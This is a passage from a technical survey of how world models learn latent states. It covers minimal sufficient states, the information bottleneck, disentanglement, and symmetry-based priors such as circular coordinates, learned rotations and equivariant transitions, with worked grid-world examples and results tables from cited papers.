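Predicting rewards and transitions requires only 24 latent states. Rotating the agent and its heading a quarter turn about the centre does not change the rewards it can earn or the walls it will meet, so four situations can share one latent state. The first two coordinates of the mixed code, a and b, distinguish exactly these 24 cases. A left turn takes (a, b) to (b, −a), and a forward step adds 1 to a unless a wall is in the way. The minimal state is therefore the mixed code without its heading. No probe, however flexible, can recover the agent's east–west position x from this state,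 and if all headings are equally common, the best guess for x is always zero.

If the state only has to preserve value, more situations can be merged. Suppose the centre is either two squares ahead and one to the left, or one square ahead and two to the left. In both situations, the agent needs three more actions after stepping forward, four after turning left and five after turning right, so each action has the same Q* in both. But after stepping forward, the agent should step forward again if the centre was two squares ahead, and turn left if it was one square ahead, so a state that merges the two situations can't support a rollout. Merging this pair and its mirror image leaves 22 states.

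Two situations are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to situations that are themselves bisimilar. The minimal state for rewards and transitions merges exactly the bisimilar situations. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) points out that this standard is often pessimistic, because it compares situations under all actions, including bad ones. A looser version compares them under only one policy.

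Trained models meet such conditions only approximately. For a model that learns to predict rewards and next latent states, *DeepMDP* (2019) proves a bound of the form

bisimulation distance ≤ C × latent distance + error

The bisimulation distance is zero for bisimilar situations. The constant C depends on the discount and on how sharply rewards and transitions can change. The error term vanishes when the worst-case prediction errors are zero, so a perfect model never gives the same latent state to situations that aren't bisimilar. It may still give different latent states to bisimilar situations, so accurate prediction can establish that the latent state is sufficient but not that it is minimal.

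Kim states three propositions about such targets. The most favourable case is an exact belief state, which lists the probability of each possible true state given the history. If the environment's rules are known, a belief state is sufficient to predict observations and compute the optimal value of any reward that depends on the true state.

Kim's next proposition is that predicting observations is not always enough for control. Suppose a card at the start of an episode shows which of two squares will give a reward, and the agent never observes its rewards. The card has no effect on later images, so a state that only predicts images can omit what the card showed. Ni and colleagues exclude this case by making reward part of the observation target.

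The remaining proposition concerns actions the recorded agent never took. Suppose only the first image shows whether a square is blocked, and the agent always walks around that square. A model can then predict every recorded step without storing whether the square is blocked, but such a model can't predict what would happen if the agent tried to enter it.

### The information bottleneck

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, use an objective that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999 to trade sufficiency against size:

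L = H(y | z) + β I(z; x)

For a world model, x is the history and y is the target. The conditional entropy H(y | z) is the uncertainty about the target that remains given the latent state z. The mutual information I(z; x) measures how much the state retains about the history, and β sets the penalty for each retained bit. As β approaches 0, the best solution is a minimal sufficient state. With a larger β, the best solution may also discard some information that helps predict the target.

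If the grid agent's 96 situations are equally common, the minimal state retains 6.6 bits for predicting images, 4.6 bits for rewards and transitions, and 4.4 bits for value.

### Why minimality leaves the coordinates free

Let φ be an encoder that produces a minimal sufficient state, and let m be any invertible function on its latent states. We can define a new encoder by φ′(h) = m(φ(h)).

The new state is sufficient. Some function g computes the target from the old state, so T(h) = g(φ(h)). Since m is invertible, g ∘ m⁻¹ computes the same target from the new state, so T(h) = g(m⁻¹(φ′(h))). If the target includes a transition, we can adjust the transition to match m, as for faithful models.

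The new state is also minimal. Let σ be any sufficient encoder. Because φ is minimal, φ(h) = k(σ(h)) for some function k. Then φ′(h) = m(k(σ(h))), so the new state is also a function of σ(h).

Conversely, if two encoders both produce minimal sufficient states, an invertible function maps one encoder's states to the other's. Minimality therefore determines the state only up to an invertible map, which is the weakest guarantee in the table of identifiability results. It determines which histories share a latent state, but not which numbers represent that state. For example, there are about 6 × 10²³ ways to number the grid agent's 24 latent states from 1 to 24, and each gives a minimal code with a single coordinate.

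The information bottleneck has the same limitation, because applying an invertible map to z changes neither H(y | z) nor I(z; x). Achille and Soatto note that any such map preserves sufficiency, minimality and invariance to irrelevant variables.

### When the minimal state is a sum

Suppose an object has position (x, y) on an unbounded plane, each action adds a known step (u, v), and the reward at each moment is s = x + y. The next value of s is s + u + v, so s is sufficient for rewards and transitions. It is also minimal, because any other sufficient state must determine the reward, which is s.

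If x and y are independent and follow the same distribution, the best prediction of x from s is half of s plus a constant. The R² from latent to factor is 0.5 for both x and y, whatever kind of probe one uses. The latent state has one coordinate, its transition is an addition, and it predicts reward perfectly. But an increase of 1 in x changes the latent state exactly as an increase of 1 in y does, so no later change of coordinates can separate x from y.

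Suppose two fuel tanks feed one engine, and only the total amount of fuel affects how long the engine runs. A minimal state then stores only the total. This perfectly represents the factor that matters to the engine's controller, but it omits the left tank's level, which a monitor needs in order to warn when that tank is empty.

Walls can change what the minimal state must contain. On the five-by-five walled grid, stepping east from (1, 1) raises x + y from 2 to 3. At (2, 0) the sum is also 2, but a wall blocks the step and the sum stays at 2. The minimal state must now distinguish all 25 squares, so it contains both x and y, though an invertible function can still mix them.

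Some definitions of minimality assume that the factors are already separate. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) defines a sufficient set of state variables as minimal if removing any variable destroys sufficiency. On the unbounded plane, that definition keeps both x and y because the reward depends on each. It selects among given variables, so it can't replace x and y with their sum, but it doesn't explain how a model would find x and y.

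### A heading in one number or two

A single angle θ between 0° and 360° and the pair (cos θ, sin θ) contain the same information, so either can be part of a minimal state. But during a full turn, the single angle jumps from 360° back to 0°, while the pair rotates continuously.

No continuous code can assign a different real number to every heading. Let f(θ) be a continuous real-valued code, and consider the difference f(θ) − f(θ + 180°). This difference changes sign when θ increases by 180°, so it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point, two opposite headings have the same code. A network with continuous outputs must therefore confuse some headings or approximate a jump in the code with a very steep stretch, where a small error in the code becomes a large error in the angle.

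The extra coordinate also simplifies the readout. A monitor given (cos θ, sin θ) can check whether the agent faces within 45° of east with one threshold, cos θ > 0.71. A monitor given only θ needs two, because the heading may be below 45° or above 315°.

A single coordinate that wraps around, like the one Delliaux and colleagues used, also avoids the jump, but only if the probe and the distance measure wrap around too.

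### What minimality does remove

Achille and Soatto have a stronger case for minimality when it comes to irrelevant detail. They call a variable n a nuisance if it affects the input but is independent of the target, as the pattern of the wallpaper might be for a robot. For any sufficient state,

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

The right-hand side is the information the state retains beyond what the target requires. Reducing it limits what the state can contain about any nuisance, without requiring a list of nuisances. In their experiment, they trained classifiers on handwritten digits covered with random squares while limiting the information in the network's weights. With tighter limits, the representation contained less information about the squares but still identified the digits.

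How much this helps depends on the target. Quellec (2026), in *Constrained latent state modeling*, simulated a point moving in a box and gave a model 12 noisy measurements of it. Some of these depended on scales, offsets and sensor biases that stayed fixed within an episode and varied between episodes. The latent state had four coordinates, as many as the point's true position and velocity. Each row averages five training runs:

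| Training objective | Prediction error, five steps | Linear R², latent to state | Accuracy in identifying the sensor condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.017 | 0.63 | 99% |
| Mixed objective, most accurate predictions | 0.014 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Mixed objective, highest linear R² | 0.093 | 0.85 | 27% |

Chance accuracy in the last column is 25%. The mixed objectives added terms for a predictable transition and less correlated coordinates, among others. The model in the last row also had a penalty for revealing the sensor condition. The models in the first two rows had similar prediction error and both kept the sensor information, but the second was considerably easier to read with a linear probe. So two states can be nearly equally useful for prediction and still differ in readability.

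The error in the last row was higher mainly because the measurements depended on the sensor condition. Quellec calculated that a state with no information about the condition would have an error of at least 0.088. When the model had to predict only the six measurements that did not depend on the condition, accuracy in identifying the condition fell to 26% without any penalty. Choosing those six required knowing how the sensors worked.

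### Do independent coordinates match the factors?

Achille and Soatto also argue that training can favour independent coordinates. They measure dependence with total correlation, the divergence between the joint distribution of the coordinates and the product of their separate distributions:

TC(z) = KL(p(z) ‖ p(z₁) p(z₂) ⋯ pₙ(zₙ))

Total correlation is zero if and only if the coordinates are independent, and the paper defines a state as disentangled when its total correlation is zero. An invertible map that mixes the coordinates can change the total correlation, but it leaves both terms of the bottleneck unchanged.

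For a single linear layer z = Wx whose weights carry random multiplicative noise, Achille and Soatto show that the sum of the information z keeps about x, I(z; x), and the total correlation among z's coordinates, TC(z), falls as the noise grows. The proof assumes that the outputs are roughly Gaussian, and a version with explicit bounds assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated. Their bound for several layers covers I(z; x) but not total correlation. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) cites a related result that the bottleneck loss also limits total correlation if one assumes a prior with independent coordinates.

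Noise weakens the reparametrisation argument. If a designer adds noise of fixed size after encoding, stretching a coordinate lets it carry more information, so some invertible changes affect the loss. Rotating the code still makes no difference if the noise is Gaussian and equal in all directions. Noise that acts on each coordinate separately, in proportion to that coordinate's size, can make some axes better than others.

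But even perfectly independent coordinates need not match the factors. Take two Gaussian factors with variance 1, and compare the code (x, y) with the same code rotated by 45°:

| Correlation between x and y | Total correlation of (x, y) | Total correlation of the rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 bits | 0 |

Requiring independent coordinates gives no reason to choose the true factors in the first row, and it favours the mixture in the second. The second row resembles data from an agent that usually walks from the south-west corner to the north-east. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, a linear rotation would make the coordinates dependent, but the earlier impossibility results show that a nonlinear encoder can still mix the factors into new independent coordinates.

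Favoring independent coordinates also penalizes useful codes for angles. If the grid agent's four headings are equally common, the pair (cos θ, sin θ) has a total correlation of 1 bit, while a single number from 1 to 4 has none. Achille and Soatto's experiments measured overfitting and nuisance information but did not test whether individual coordinates matched known factors.

### Networks that separate factors anyway

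Better evidence for the opposing view comes from networks that could have used a mixed code but didn't. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. Each of the 432 possible symbols combined one output from every process, but the symbols' numbering did not reveal these five parts. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol.

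To predict well, a network has to track what the past reveals about each process. A joint description of all five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Five separate descriptions vary in two dimensions each, or ten in total. When the processes are independent given the symbols, the joint description is the product of the separate ones, so the two contain the same information and minimality gives no reason to choose between them.

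The transformers learned the separate descriptions. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in their activations, whereas the joint description would have needed 135. The parts of the activations that represented different processes were nearly at right angles to each other. Larger transformers gave similar results, so limited model size does not explain why they learned separate descriptions. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less consistent pattern.

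The team then replaced some symbols with random ones, which made the separate descriptions lose information useful for prediction. The transformers still settled on about ten dimensions early in training. With a lot of noise, they gradually expanded into more dimensions as further training reduced the prediction error. The early preference for separate descriptions must come from the network and the way it learns, since those descriptions were no longer sufficient.

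*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the underlying mathematics to two agents that respond to each other. If the beliefs about the agents start out uncorrelated, a network can keep storing those beliefs as separate parts without losing information.

These results show that gradient training can separate factors into subspaces, rather than single coordinates, without a special penalty, at least in small artificial processes. Shai and colleagues located each two-dimensional subspace by varying one known process while holding the other four fixed, and they say that finding them without labels will need new tools. Every process in their data also mattered for prediction, whereas the reward in the example depends only on x + y.

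### Making the transition simple

Saanum, Dayan and Schulz (2024), in *Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models*, simplify the transition instead of shrinking the state. Their Parsimonious Latent Space Model (PLSM) predicts the change that an action makes to the latent state, and limits how much that change depends on the state. One network condenses the latent state and the action into a query qₜ, and another computes the change from the query and the action:

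qₜ = g(zₜ, aₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = zₜ + d(qₜ, aₜ)

L = ‖zₜ₊₁ − ẑₜ₊₁‖² + β‖qₜ‖²

Penalising the query's size is a practical way to reduce I(z; Δ | a), the information that the latent state provides about the change Δ once the action is known. This information is zero if each action always changes the latent state in the same way. Like any method trained to predict latent states, this one also needs a safeguard against collapse.

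If we ignore steps into walls and assume that all 100 combinations of square and heading are equally common, the grid agent's two codes score differently on this measure. In the separated code, the effect of every action depends only on the heading, which gives 2 bits. In the mixed code, a forward step always adds 1 to a, which gives 0 bits, but a turn has a different effect for each of the 100 combinations, which gives 6.6 bits. The average over a forward step and the two turns is 2 bits for the separated code and 4.4 bits for the mixed code, so in this example the more readable state also has the simpler transition.

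But the measure can't detect linear mixing. If an invertible matrix A turns z into Az, it also turns Δ into AΔ, and the information shared between z and Δ stays the same. A rotation also leaves the prediction error unchanged, so PLSM's loss can discourage nonlinear mixing but doesn't encourage aligning factors with single coordinates.

Saanum and colleagues tested the idea in several existing systems. It improved the long-range prediction of latent states on five of six datasets. The exception was the video game *Pong*, where the opponent's paddle moves independently of the agent's actions. Removing the restriction from half of the latent state fixed this. The method also improved control on four of five simulated robot tasks when added to the predecessor of TD-MPC2.

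The Atari results are weaker than the average suggests. Across 26 games, the mean score rose from 61.5% to 67.1% of human performance, but only ten games improved, and a large gain in *Up'n Down* accounts for the whole increase. Based on the published scores, the average falls by about one percentage point without that game.

The most direct comparison of readability uses a small grid world with a wall in the middle. PLSM's latent states formed a regular pattern that resembled the grid, while the unrestricted model's formed a warped one. Penalising the size of the latent state only shrank the warped pattern, and it worked substantially worse on the prediction tasks than penalising the query.

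In a separate test with four moving shapes, probes recovered the shapes' positions, sizes and orientations accurately from PLSM's latent states, but much less accurately from its queries. When an action affected only one shape, the query contained more information than usual about that shape. The test shows that the latent state contains these factors, but not that the penalty made them easier to read, because it compared latent states with queries rather than PLSM with an unrestricted model.

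## Latent spaces built from known symmetries

PLSM requires no knowledge of the environment, because it only penalises actions whose effects depend heavily on the state. A designer who knows one of the environment's symmetries can build it into the latent space, as Delliaux and colleagues did with their circular coordinates. They report that this approach leads to "simpler and more disentangled representations".

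### A coordinate that wraps around

In their models, each latent coordinate is either an ordinary number or an angle from 0 to 2π. A network Δ takes the latent state and the action and returns the change in each coordinate:

ẑₜ₊₁ = zₜ ⊕ Δ(zₜ, aₜ)

For an ordinary number, ⊕ is addition. For an angle, it is addition that starts again from 0 on reaching 2π.

The ring of seven cells shows how this helps. If the cells are numbered from 0 to 6 and cell n is at the angle 2πn/7, a step to the right adds 2π/7, or about 51°. From cell 6, at 12π/7, this step leads to 14π/7 = 2π, the same angle as cell 0, so one rule covers all seven cells. If the cells were at 0, 1, …, 6 on a number line, the model would have to add 1 in every cell except the last, where it would have to subtract 6.

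Several step sizes are possible on the circle. If every step adds the same angle, seven steps must make a whole number of turns, so the angle is 2πk/7 for some whole number k. Any k from 1 to 6 gives each cell its own angle, but k = 3 would put neighbouring cells 154° apart. Delliaux and colleagues penalise latent steps above a set length, and their trained model used k = 1.

The step doesn't have to be the same in every cell either, because Δ receives the latent state as well as the action. A model can therefore predict perfectly with the cells in any order around the circle. The designers build in the wrap-around, but the model has to learn a step that doesn't depend on the state.

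### The contrastive loss and the mask

To prevent collapse, Delliaux and colleagues use a contrastive loss called InfoNCE:

L = −log [ e^(−d(ẑ, z)/τ) / ( e^(−d(ẑ, z)/τ) + Σ e^(−d(ẑ, z⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here ẑ is the predicted next state, z is the encoding of the real next observation, and each z⁻ is the encoding of the next observation from some other transition. The function d measures distance, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to it. The loss is close to zero when the prediction is much nearer to z than to any z⁻. If the encoder maps everything to one point, all the distances are zero, so with 31 encodings z⁻ the loss is log 32, or about 3.5.

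Neither the circle nor this loss tells the model which factor belongs on the circle. The designers supply that information with a mask. For each action a, a list σ(a) names the coordinates that the action must leave alone, and an extra loss term penalises any change to them:

L_mask = | Δ(z, a) restricted to the coordinates in σ(a) |

In MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent can step forward or turn right, the model represents the heading with one angle, z₁, and the position with two ordinary coordinates, z₂ and z₃. The list for turning contains z₂ and z₃, and the list for stepping forward contains z₁. When the researchers use the mask, they also draw the wrong candidates only from transitions with the same action.

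### Three environments

Delliaux and colleagues tested whether their models could predict transitions that they had not seen in training. They ranked candidate next states and counted how often the right one came first. One comparison model had the same number of latent coordinates but no geometric prior. The other was PRAE, an earlier method by Elise van der Pol and colleagues that also trains for equivariance under actions. The table gives percentages with their spreads:

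| Environment | With the prior | Without the prior | PRAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus, 5 × 5 | 96.0 ± 8.0 | 56.0 ± 8.0 | 12.0 ± 9.8 |
| MiniGrid, 5 × 5 | 85.6 ± 14.3 | 13.3 ± 5.7 | 24.4 ± 10.9 |
| VizDoom | 81.0 ± 3.8 | 59.3 ± 5.0 | 42.4 ± 20.7 |

Torus, the grid that wraps around in both directions, has 50 transitions, so the held-out tenth is five. The averages and spreads are consistent with five training runs, in which case 96% would be 24 correct predictions out of 25, and 56% would be 14. All three models always had the right answer among their top five. MiniGrid has 184 transitions, and about 18 were held out.

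The VizDoom result is stronger evidence. VizDoom is a three-dimensional first-person game, and here the model receives colour images of a single room with textured walls. The data consist of 100,000 transitions from an agent acting at random, with a fifth reserved for testing. Each turn is 36°, so ten turns make a full circle.

With 40,000 or 80,000 training transitions, the VizDoom model with the prior did better on unseen transitions than the model without the prior did on its own training data. The model without the prior therefore failed to fit its training data, in addition to overfitting.

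One possible reason is that models with the same number of coordinates can't always represent the same shapes. A circle takes up one coordinate in Delliaux and colleagues' models, but an ordinary latent space needs two to represent it without a break. On Torus, the comparison model had two ordinary coordinates, and no continuous one-to-one map can fit a torus into a plane. Delliaux and colleagues write that the prior also beat a model with more latent dimensions, but no row in their results table has that label.

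The researchers also trained agents to reach a goal, adding synthetic transitions from each frozen model to the recorded data. Learning curves averaged over five runs were better for the model with the prior. However, the model without the prior also used a different loss, so the comparison does not isolate the prior's effect.

### What the mask settles by itself

The evidence for disentanglement consists of plots. In the main one for VizDoom, the agent walks forward for 30 steps, stands idle for another 30 to lose its momentum, and then turns right ten times. During the turns, z₁ moves around the circle while z₂ and z₃ stay at one point. Neither the main text nor the appendices give a modularity score or any other measure of disentanglement. The appendices define only two ranking measures, hits among the top k and mean reciprocal rank, and neither would change under a rotation of the coordinates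 that preserved all distances.

The plots show separation, but the mask penalises exactly the movement that is absent from them. In MiniGrid, if the model predicts perfectly and the mask penalty is zero, a turn leaves z₂ and z₃ unchanged on every square. Turning takes the agent through all four headings, so z₂ and z₃ cannot depend on the heading, whatever the geometry of the latent space.

The mask constrains the heading coordinate, z₁, less. A forward step must leave z₁ unchanged, but an agent facing east can only walk along its own row, so z₁ could have a different value for east in each row. A turn that adds the same angle in every state would rule this out, because the value for east in any row would then equal the value for north in any column plus a fixed amount, so all rows would have to agree. A single ordinary coordinate can't have such a turn, because four equal turns restore the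 original heading and so must add up to zero, which makes each turn zero. A circular coordinate can, so it could help separate the factors, but Δ can still depend on the position, so the architecture permits a fixed turn without requiring one.

The observations in the two grid worlds also partly reveal the factors the encoder is supposed to find. In Torus, the input lists the agent's row and column in separate blocks of numbers, and MiniGrid adds a third block for the heading. Only VizDoom requires the encoder to find the factors in an image. The mask is only approximately right there, because an agent that turns soon after stepping forward is still sliding, so its position changes during the turn.

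Delliaux and colleagues never state whether the model without the prior had the mask. If it didn't, the table could reflect the mask, the circle or both. Four versions would tell them apart:

| | Angle for the heading | Ordinary coordinates only |
|---|---|---|
| With the mask | The full model | Effect of the mask alone |
| Without the mask | Effect of the circle alone | Plain model |

All four versions would need the same loss and the same method for drawing wrong candidates. The versions with ordinary coordinates should also be run with two coordinates for the heading. A modularity score that treats the heading as one factor would show whether the circle improves separation or only prediction. A fifth version with a deliberately wrong mask would show how much the results depend on the designer's knowledge.

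Another option is to learn the mask. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) describes a mechanism that learns which latent components an image transformation affects.

Delliaux and colleagues' method requires knowing which factors wrap around and which actions affect them, but not how many steps make a full circle. They represented position in MiniGrid and VizDoom as an ordinary plane, which avoids imposing a symmetry that the walls would break. They didn't test a wrong or approximate symmetry, and their algorithm assumes a deterministic environment.

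### Learning the rotations instead

Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, start with less knowledge. Their encoder maps each observation to a point on the unit sphere in n dimensions, and each action multiplies the latent vector by its own rotation matrix. Any such matrix is a product of rotations in the planes spanned by pairs of axes. Four dimensions have six such planes, so the model learns six angles for each action. During training, the model encodes one observation, applies the matrices for the next few actions and decodes the results, which are compared with the real observations.

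As Caselles-Dupré and colleagues found, learned matrices can predict well and still mix horizontal with vertical position. Quessard and colleagues therefore penalise every rotation an action uses beyond its largest one:

L_ent = sum over actions of (sum of squared angles, leaving out the largest)

The penalty is zero if each action rotates a single plane. In the diagonal code described earlier for the five-by-five grid, every compass step rotates two planes by 72°, so the penalty is 4 × (2π/5)², or about 6.3. A code with one plane for each compass direction scores 0. The penalty partly replaces Delliaux and colleagues' mask, without requiring anyone to specify which action belongs to which coordinates. The code it favours still depends on the available actions. If the agent could only move diagonally, the penalty would favour the diagonal code.

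On a 10 × 10 wrap-around grid, the penalty was 0.00012 when the researchers trained with it and 0.32 when they didn't. With the penalty, moving up or down rotated one plane by 36° and moving left or right rotated another. The method also found the torus when each position had an arbitrary label instead of a picture, whereas two image autoencoders found no structure. In a scene with a teapot, three latent dimensions held its orientation and two held the background colour, which is the most separation the symmetry-based definition allows for such a scene.

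These results concern the action matrices, so they are direct evidence about how the latent state moves. The researchers didn't probe the states for factors. They found that the penalty improved long-range predictions across 20 training runs. Both versions also beat a model without rotations, but that model had to decode and re-encode an image at every step, which added errors.

An appendix contains a less obvious problem. On images of cars and simple shapes, each factor cycled through five values, so a step should rotate the latent state by a multiple of 72°. For three of the four factors, the model learned 36°. Five steps then make only half a turn, so the latent state predicted after a full cycle differs from the encoding of the same picture. This breaks the first condition of faithfulness, which compares predicted latent states with encoded ones, even though the rotations look tidy. The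 reconstruction loss doesn't detect the difference if the decoder produces the same image from both states.

The method needs no advance knowledge of the group, but it assumes that rotations can represent every action. Walls violate this assumption because a push against a wall can't be undone the way a rotation can. Quessard and colleagues tested only environments with exact symmetries, so their results don't show how much the fit degrades when this assumption fails. The number of rotation angles also grows with the square of the latent dimension.

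### Codes made of phases

Chung, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture*, represent each state as a list of 512 complex numbers of length 1. Each number is fully described by its angle, or phase. An action has a list of its own, and the transition multiplies the two lists entry by entry, which adds the phases:

phaseⱼ(next state) = phaseⱼ(state) + phaseⱼ(action), wrapping around at 2π

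The action's phases don't depend on the state, so an action has the same latent effect in every state. Delliaux and colleagues' transition allows this property but doesn't require it. Extra loss terms push the codes of different states apart and make opposite actions cancel, which requires the designer to specify which actions are opposites.

Chung and colleagues tested their model on a 10 × 10 grid with four moves, which gives 400 combinations of square and move. They trained it on 320 of these, and it predicted 87.5% of the other 80 correctly. Three ordinary networks of different sizes predicted between 0% and 1.3% correctly. The parameter count shows that the model learned a separate set of phases for each of the 100 squares, so the input didn't reveal rows and columns, whereas it did in Delliaux and colleagues' grid worlds.

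The model was also correct at the end of 34.6% of 20-step rollouts, compared with at most 6.2% for the ordinary networks. The ordinary networks were right on about 80% of all single steps because they had memorised the training data, and at that rate the chance of getting 20 steps right in a row is about 1%. The rollouts therefore mostly repeat the result on unseen combinations.

Replacing the prediction with the nearest stored state code every two steps raised the 20-step accuracy to 61.4%. Over 100 steps, accuracy was 1.8% without this correction and 38.6% with it. The correction requires a stored code for every possible state, which limits it to small, discrete environments.

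This grid has walls and doesn't wrap around, so the symmetry holds only away from the edges. In 40 of the 400 combinations, the agent pushes against a wall. If it then stays where it is, the action should add nothing to the phases, even though the same action must change them elsewhere. The model's accuracy over all combinations was 96.3%, so it must still have predicted at least 25 of these 40 correctly. This is probably because the predicted code for a square just beyond the wall is closest to the code for the square at the edge.

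A larger restriction is that multiplying complex numbers gives the same result in any order. This suits compass moves on an open grid, but no code of this type can exactly represent both stepping forward and turning, because their order matters. Chung and colleagues mention a version that uses small matrices instead of complex numbers, so that order can matter, but they didn't test it as a world model.

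The phases also show that a latent space can respect a symmetry without separating the factors. If each action adds a fixed amount, then away from the walls

phaseⱼ = cⱼ + αⱼ × row + βⱼ × column

Training does not drive αⱼ or βⱼ to zero, so a typical coordinate mixes row and column. Chung and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with a two-dimensional map of the state codes that shows the grid's layout, and with curves showing that similarity falls with distance. They report no score for individual factors.

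### Rotating the whole scene

Symmetry can also concern the scene as a whole instead of the agent's separate actions. If a robot pushes a block north, turning the robot, the block and the push by 90° gives another physically valid event. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, builds this into both the encoder φ and the transition f:

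φ(g·x) = ρ(g) φ(x)

f(ρ(g)z, g·a) = ρ(g) f(z, a)

Here g rotates the scene x and the action a, and ρ(g) is the matching rotation of the latent state. If x′ is the scene that follows, the prediction error for the rotated event is

‖f(φ(g·x), g·a) − φ(g·x′)‖ = ‖ρ(g)[f(φ(x), a) − φ(x′)]‖ = ‖f(φ(x), a) − φ(x′)‖

The last step holds because rotations preserve length, so the error is the same at every orientation, for any network weights. The designer has to know the group and how it acts on observations and actions, and the environment must have the symmetry.

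Wang trained models on simulated three-dimensional objects seen from a limited range of orientations, with 512 training transitions. An error of 1 is what a model would get by predicting no change:

| Model | Orientations seen in training | All orientations |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary, 7.4 times as many parameters | 0.22 | 3.15 |

The equivariant model is no more accurate than the ordinary model where both have data. Elsewhere, it keeps the same moderate error, while the ordinary model's predictions become worse than no prediction at all. Recorded movements of a real robot arm gave a similar pattern. The two models had errors of 0.003 and 0.004 on the original recordings. Rotating the recordings multiplied the ordinary model's error by 11 and left the equivariant model's error unchanged. The rotations were calculated rather than physically performed, so this doesn't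 test whether the robot behaves the same way at every orientation.

A simpler way to use the same knowledge is to add rotated copies of the data to the training set. With enough data, an ordinary network trained this way surpassed the equivariant model's average accuracy across orientations, but its predictions never became exactly equivariant.

For control, the planner must have the same symmetry as the model. Wang ran 48 pairs of tasks in which a simulated agent turns a T-shaped block. With a planner that treats all directions alike, rotating the task did not change the equivariant model's final error, but it increased the ordinary model's error by 3.7° on average. With a planner that limited the horizontal and vertical parts of each action separately, the equivariant model's error changed by up to 34° on individual tasks, though the average change was close to zero.

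None of these tests measures whether a person or a probe can read factors from the state. In Wang's three-dimensional models, the latent state consists of 16 vectors with three numbers each, and a rotation of the scene turns all 16 together, so the orientation is spread over all 48 numbers. An analyst could compute the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, which don't change when the scene turns. The equations don't guarantee that these quantities contain anything useful, since an encoder that outputs zero for every scene also satisfies the equations.

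### When the symmetry is only approximate

Real environments often break the symmetries that designers want to use. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) lists causes in robot control, including hidden objects, uneven surroundings and joint positions that leave the arm unable to move in some direction.

Wang measured the effect of breaking the symmetry by adding a force-like term to the simulated dynamics along one fixed axis of the room, which an equivariant model can't represent. With 512 training transitions, the strongest term raised the equivariant model's error over all orientations from 0.44 to 0.84. The ordinary model's error fell from 2.25 to 0.94, because it could learn the added term from any orientation. The equivariant model had the lower median error in all 25 combinations of strength and amount of data, though one case was nearly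 a tie and five runs were too few to establish any single difference. On the orientations seen in training, the ordinary model had the lower error at every strength with 32 or more transitions.

A companion paper, *Certified World Models* (2026), found a point at which the prior becomes harmful. The researchers started with a potential shaped like a round bowl and gradually made it steeper in one direction. With a perfectly round bowl, the equivariant model's error outside the training range was 68 to 320 times lower than the ordinary model's. The equivariant model's error rose smoothly as the bowl lost its symmetry, and the ordinary model had the lower error once the measured symmetry violation reached between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the run. Since the two experiments break the symmetry in different ways, neither gives a threshold that a designer could apply to a new environment.

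Researchers can also train a model with soft penalties for breaking a symmetry, instead of building the symmetry in exactly. In *World Models as Group Actions*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added three such penalties to video models of a moving robot, one for each rule the latent state should follow: it should stay the same if the robot does nothing, return to its starting point if the robot reverses a movement, and end at the same place for two action sequences with the same total motion. They first showed that NWM, an existing video model, breaks all three rules even when its videos look convincing. Training with the penalties reduced the violations without making the images worse.

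Their recipe itself only approximates the symmetry. It reverses an action by changing the sign of its forward, sideways and turning parts, and compares sequences by adding up these parts. Suppose a robot facing east moves forward one metre and then turns left by 90° in a single action. The reversed action moves the robot back one metre while it faces north, then turns it right by 90°, so it ends one metre east and one metre south of where it began. The discrepancy is small when each action is short, but over a long stretch of driving and turning, two sequences with equal totals can lead to clearly different places. The third penalty would then train the model to treat those places as the same.

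## Matching the latent distribution to the shape of the world

To build a symmetry into a model, a designer must know how transformations act on the observations or actions. A looser prior specifies only the distribution of the latent states, meaning how often the encoder's output falls in each region of the latent space. LeWM uses such a prior, a round Gaussian. If the factors are themselves Gaussian, combining this prior with a requirement that related observations have similar codes can recover them up to a rotation. Factors that are angles or directions need distributions with other shapes, and one of these also separates the factors.

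### The two terms of LeJEPA

LeWM adapts a method that Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, developed mainly for images. It trains an encoder on related views, such as two crops of a photograph or two nearby frames of a video. If u and u′ are the codes of two views, the loss is

L = (1 − λ) × average of ‖u − u′‖² + λ × SIGReg

The first term, alignment, pulls the codes of related views together. The second, sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg), prevents collapse by pushing the codes towards a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. It has three steps:

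1. Draw random directions in the latent space. The published code draws 256 at each training step.
2. Project every code in the batch onto each direction, which gives one list of numbers per direction.
3. Compare each list with a standard bell curve. The Epps–Pulley statistic does this by comparing the average of e^(itu) over the numbers u in the list with its value for a standard Gaussian, e^(−t²/2), at a range of values of t.

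If the projections onto all directions are standard Gaussian, the whole distribution is too. Checking only the coordinate axes is not enough. Suppose the first coordinate is standard Gaussian and the second is the same number with its sign flipped at random. Each coordinate passes the test and the two are uncorrelated, but the points form an X, and about half of the projections onto either diagonal are exactly zero.

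Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian because they wanted codes that work well for tasks nobody has specified yet, a reason unrelated to factors. The error in a linear probe's weights grows with the sum of 1/variance over the latent directions. If the total variance is 2, that sum is 2 for variances of 1 and 1, but 2.67 for 1.5 and 0.5. Equal variances are therefore the safest choice for a linear probe. A similar argument for nearest-neighbour probes singles out the Gaussian.

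### Why a Gaussian world forces a linear code

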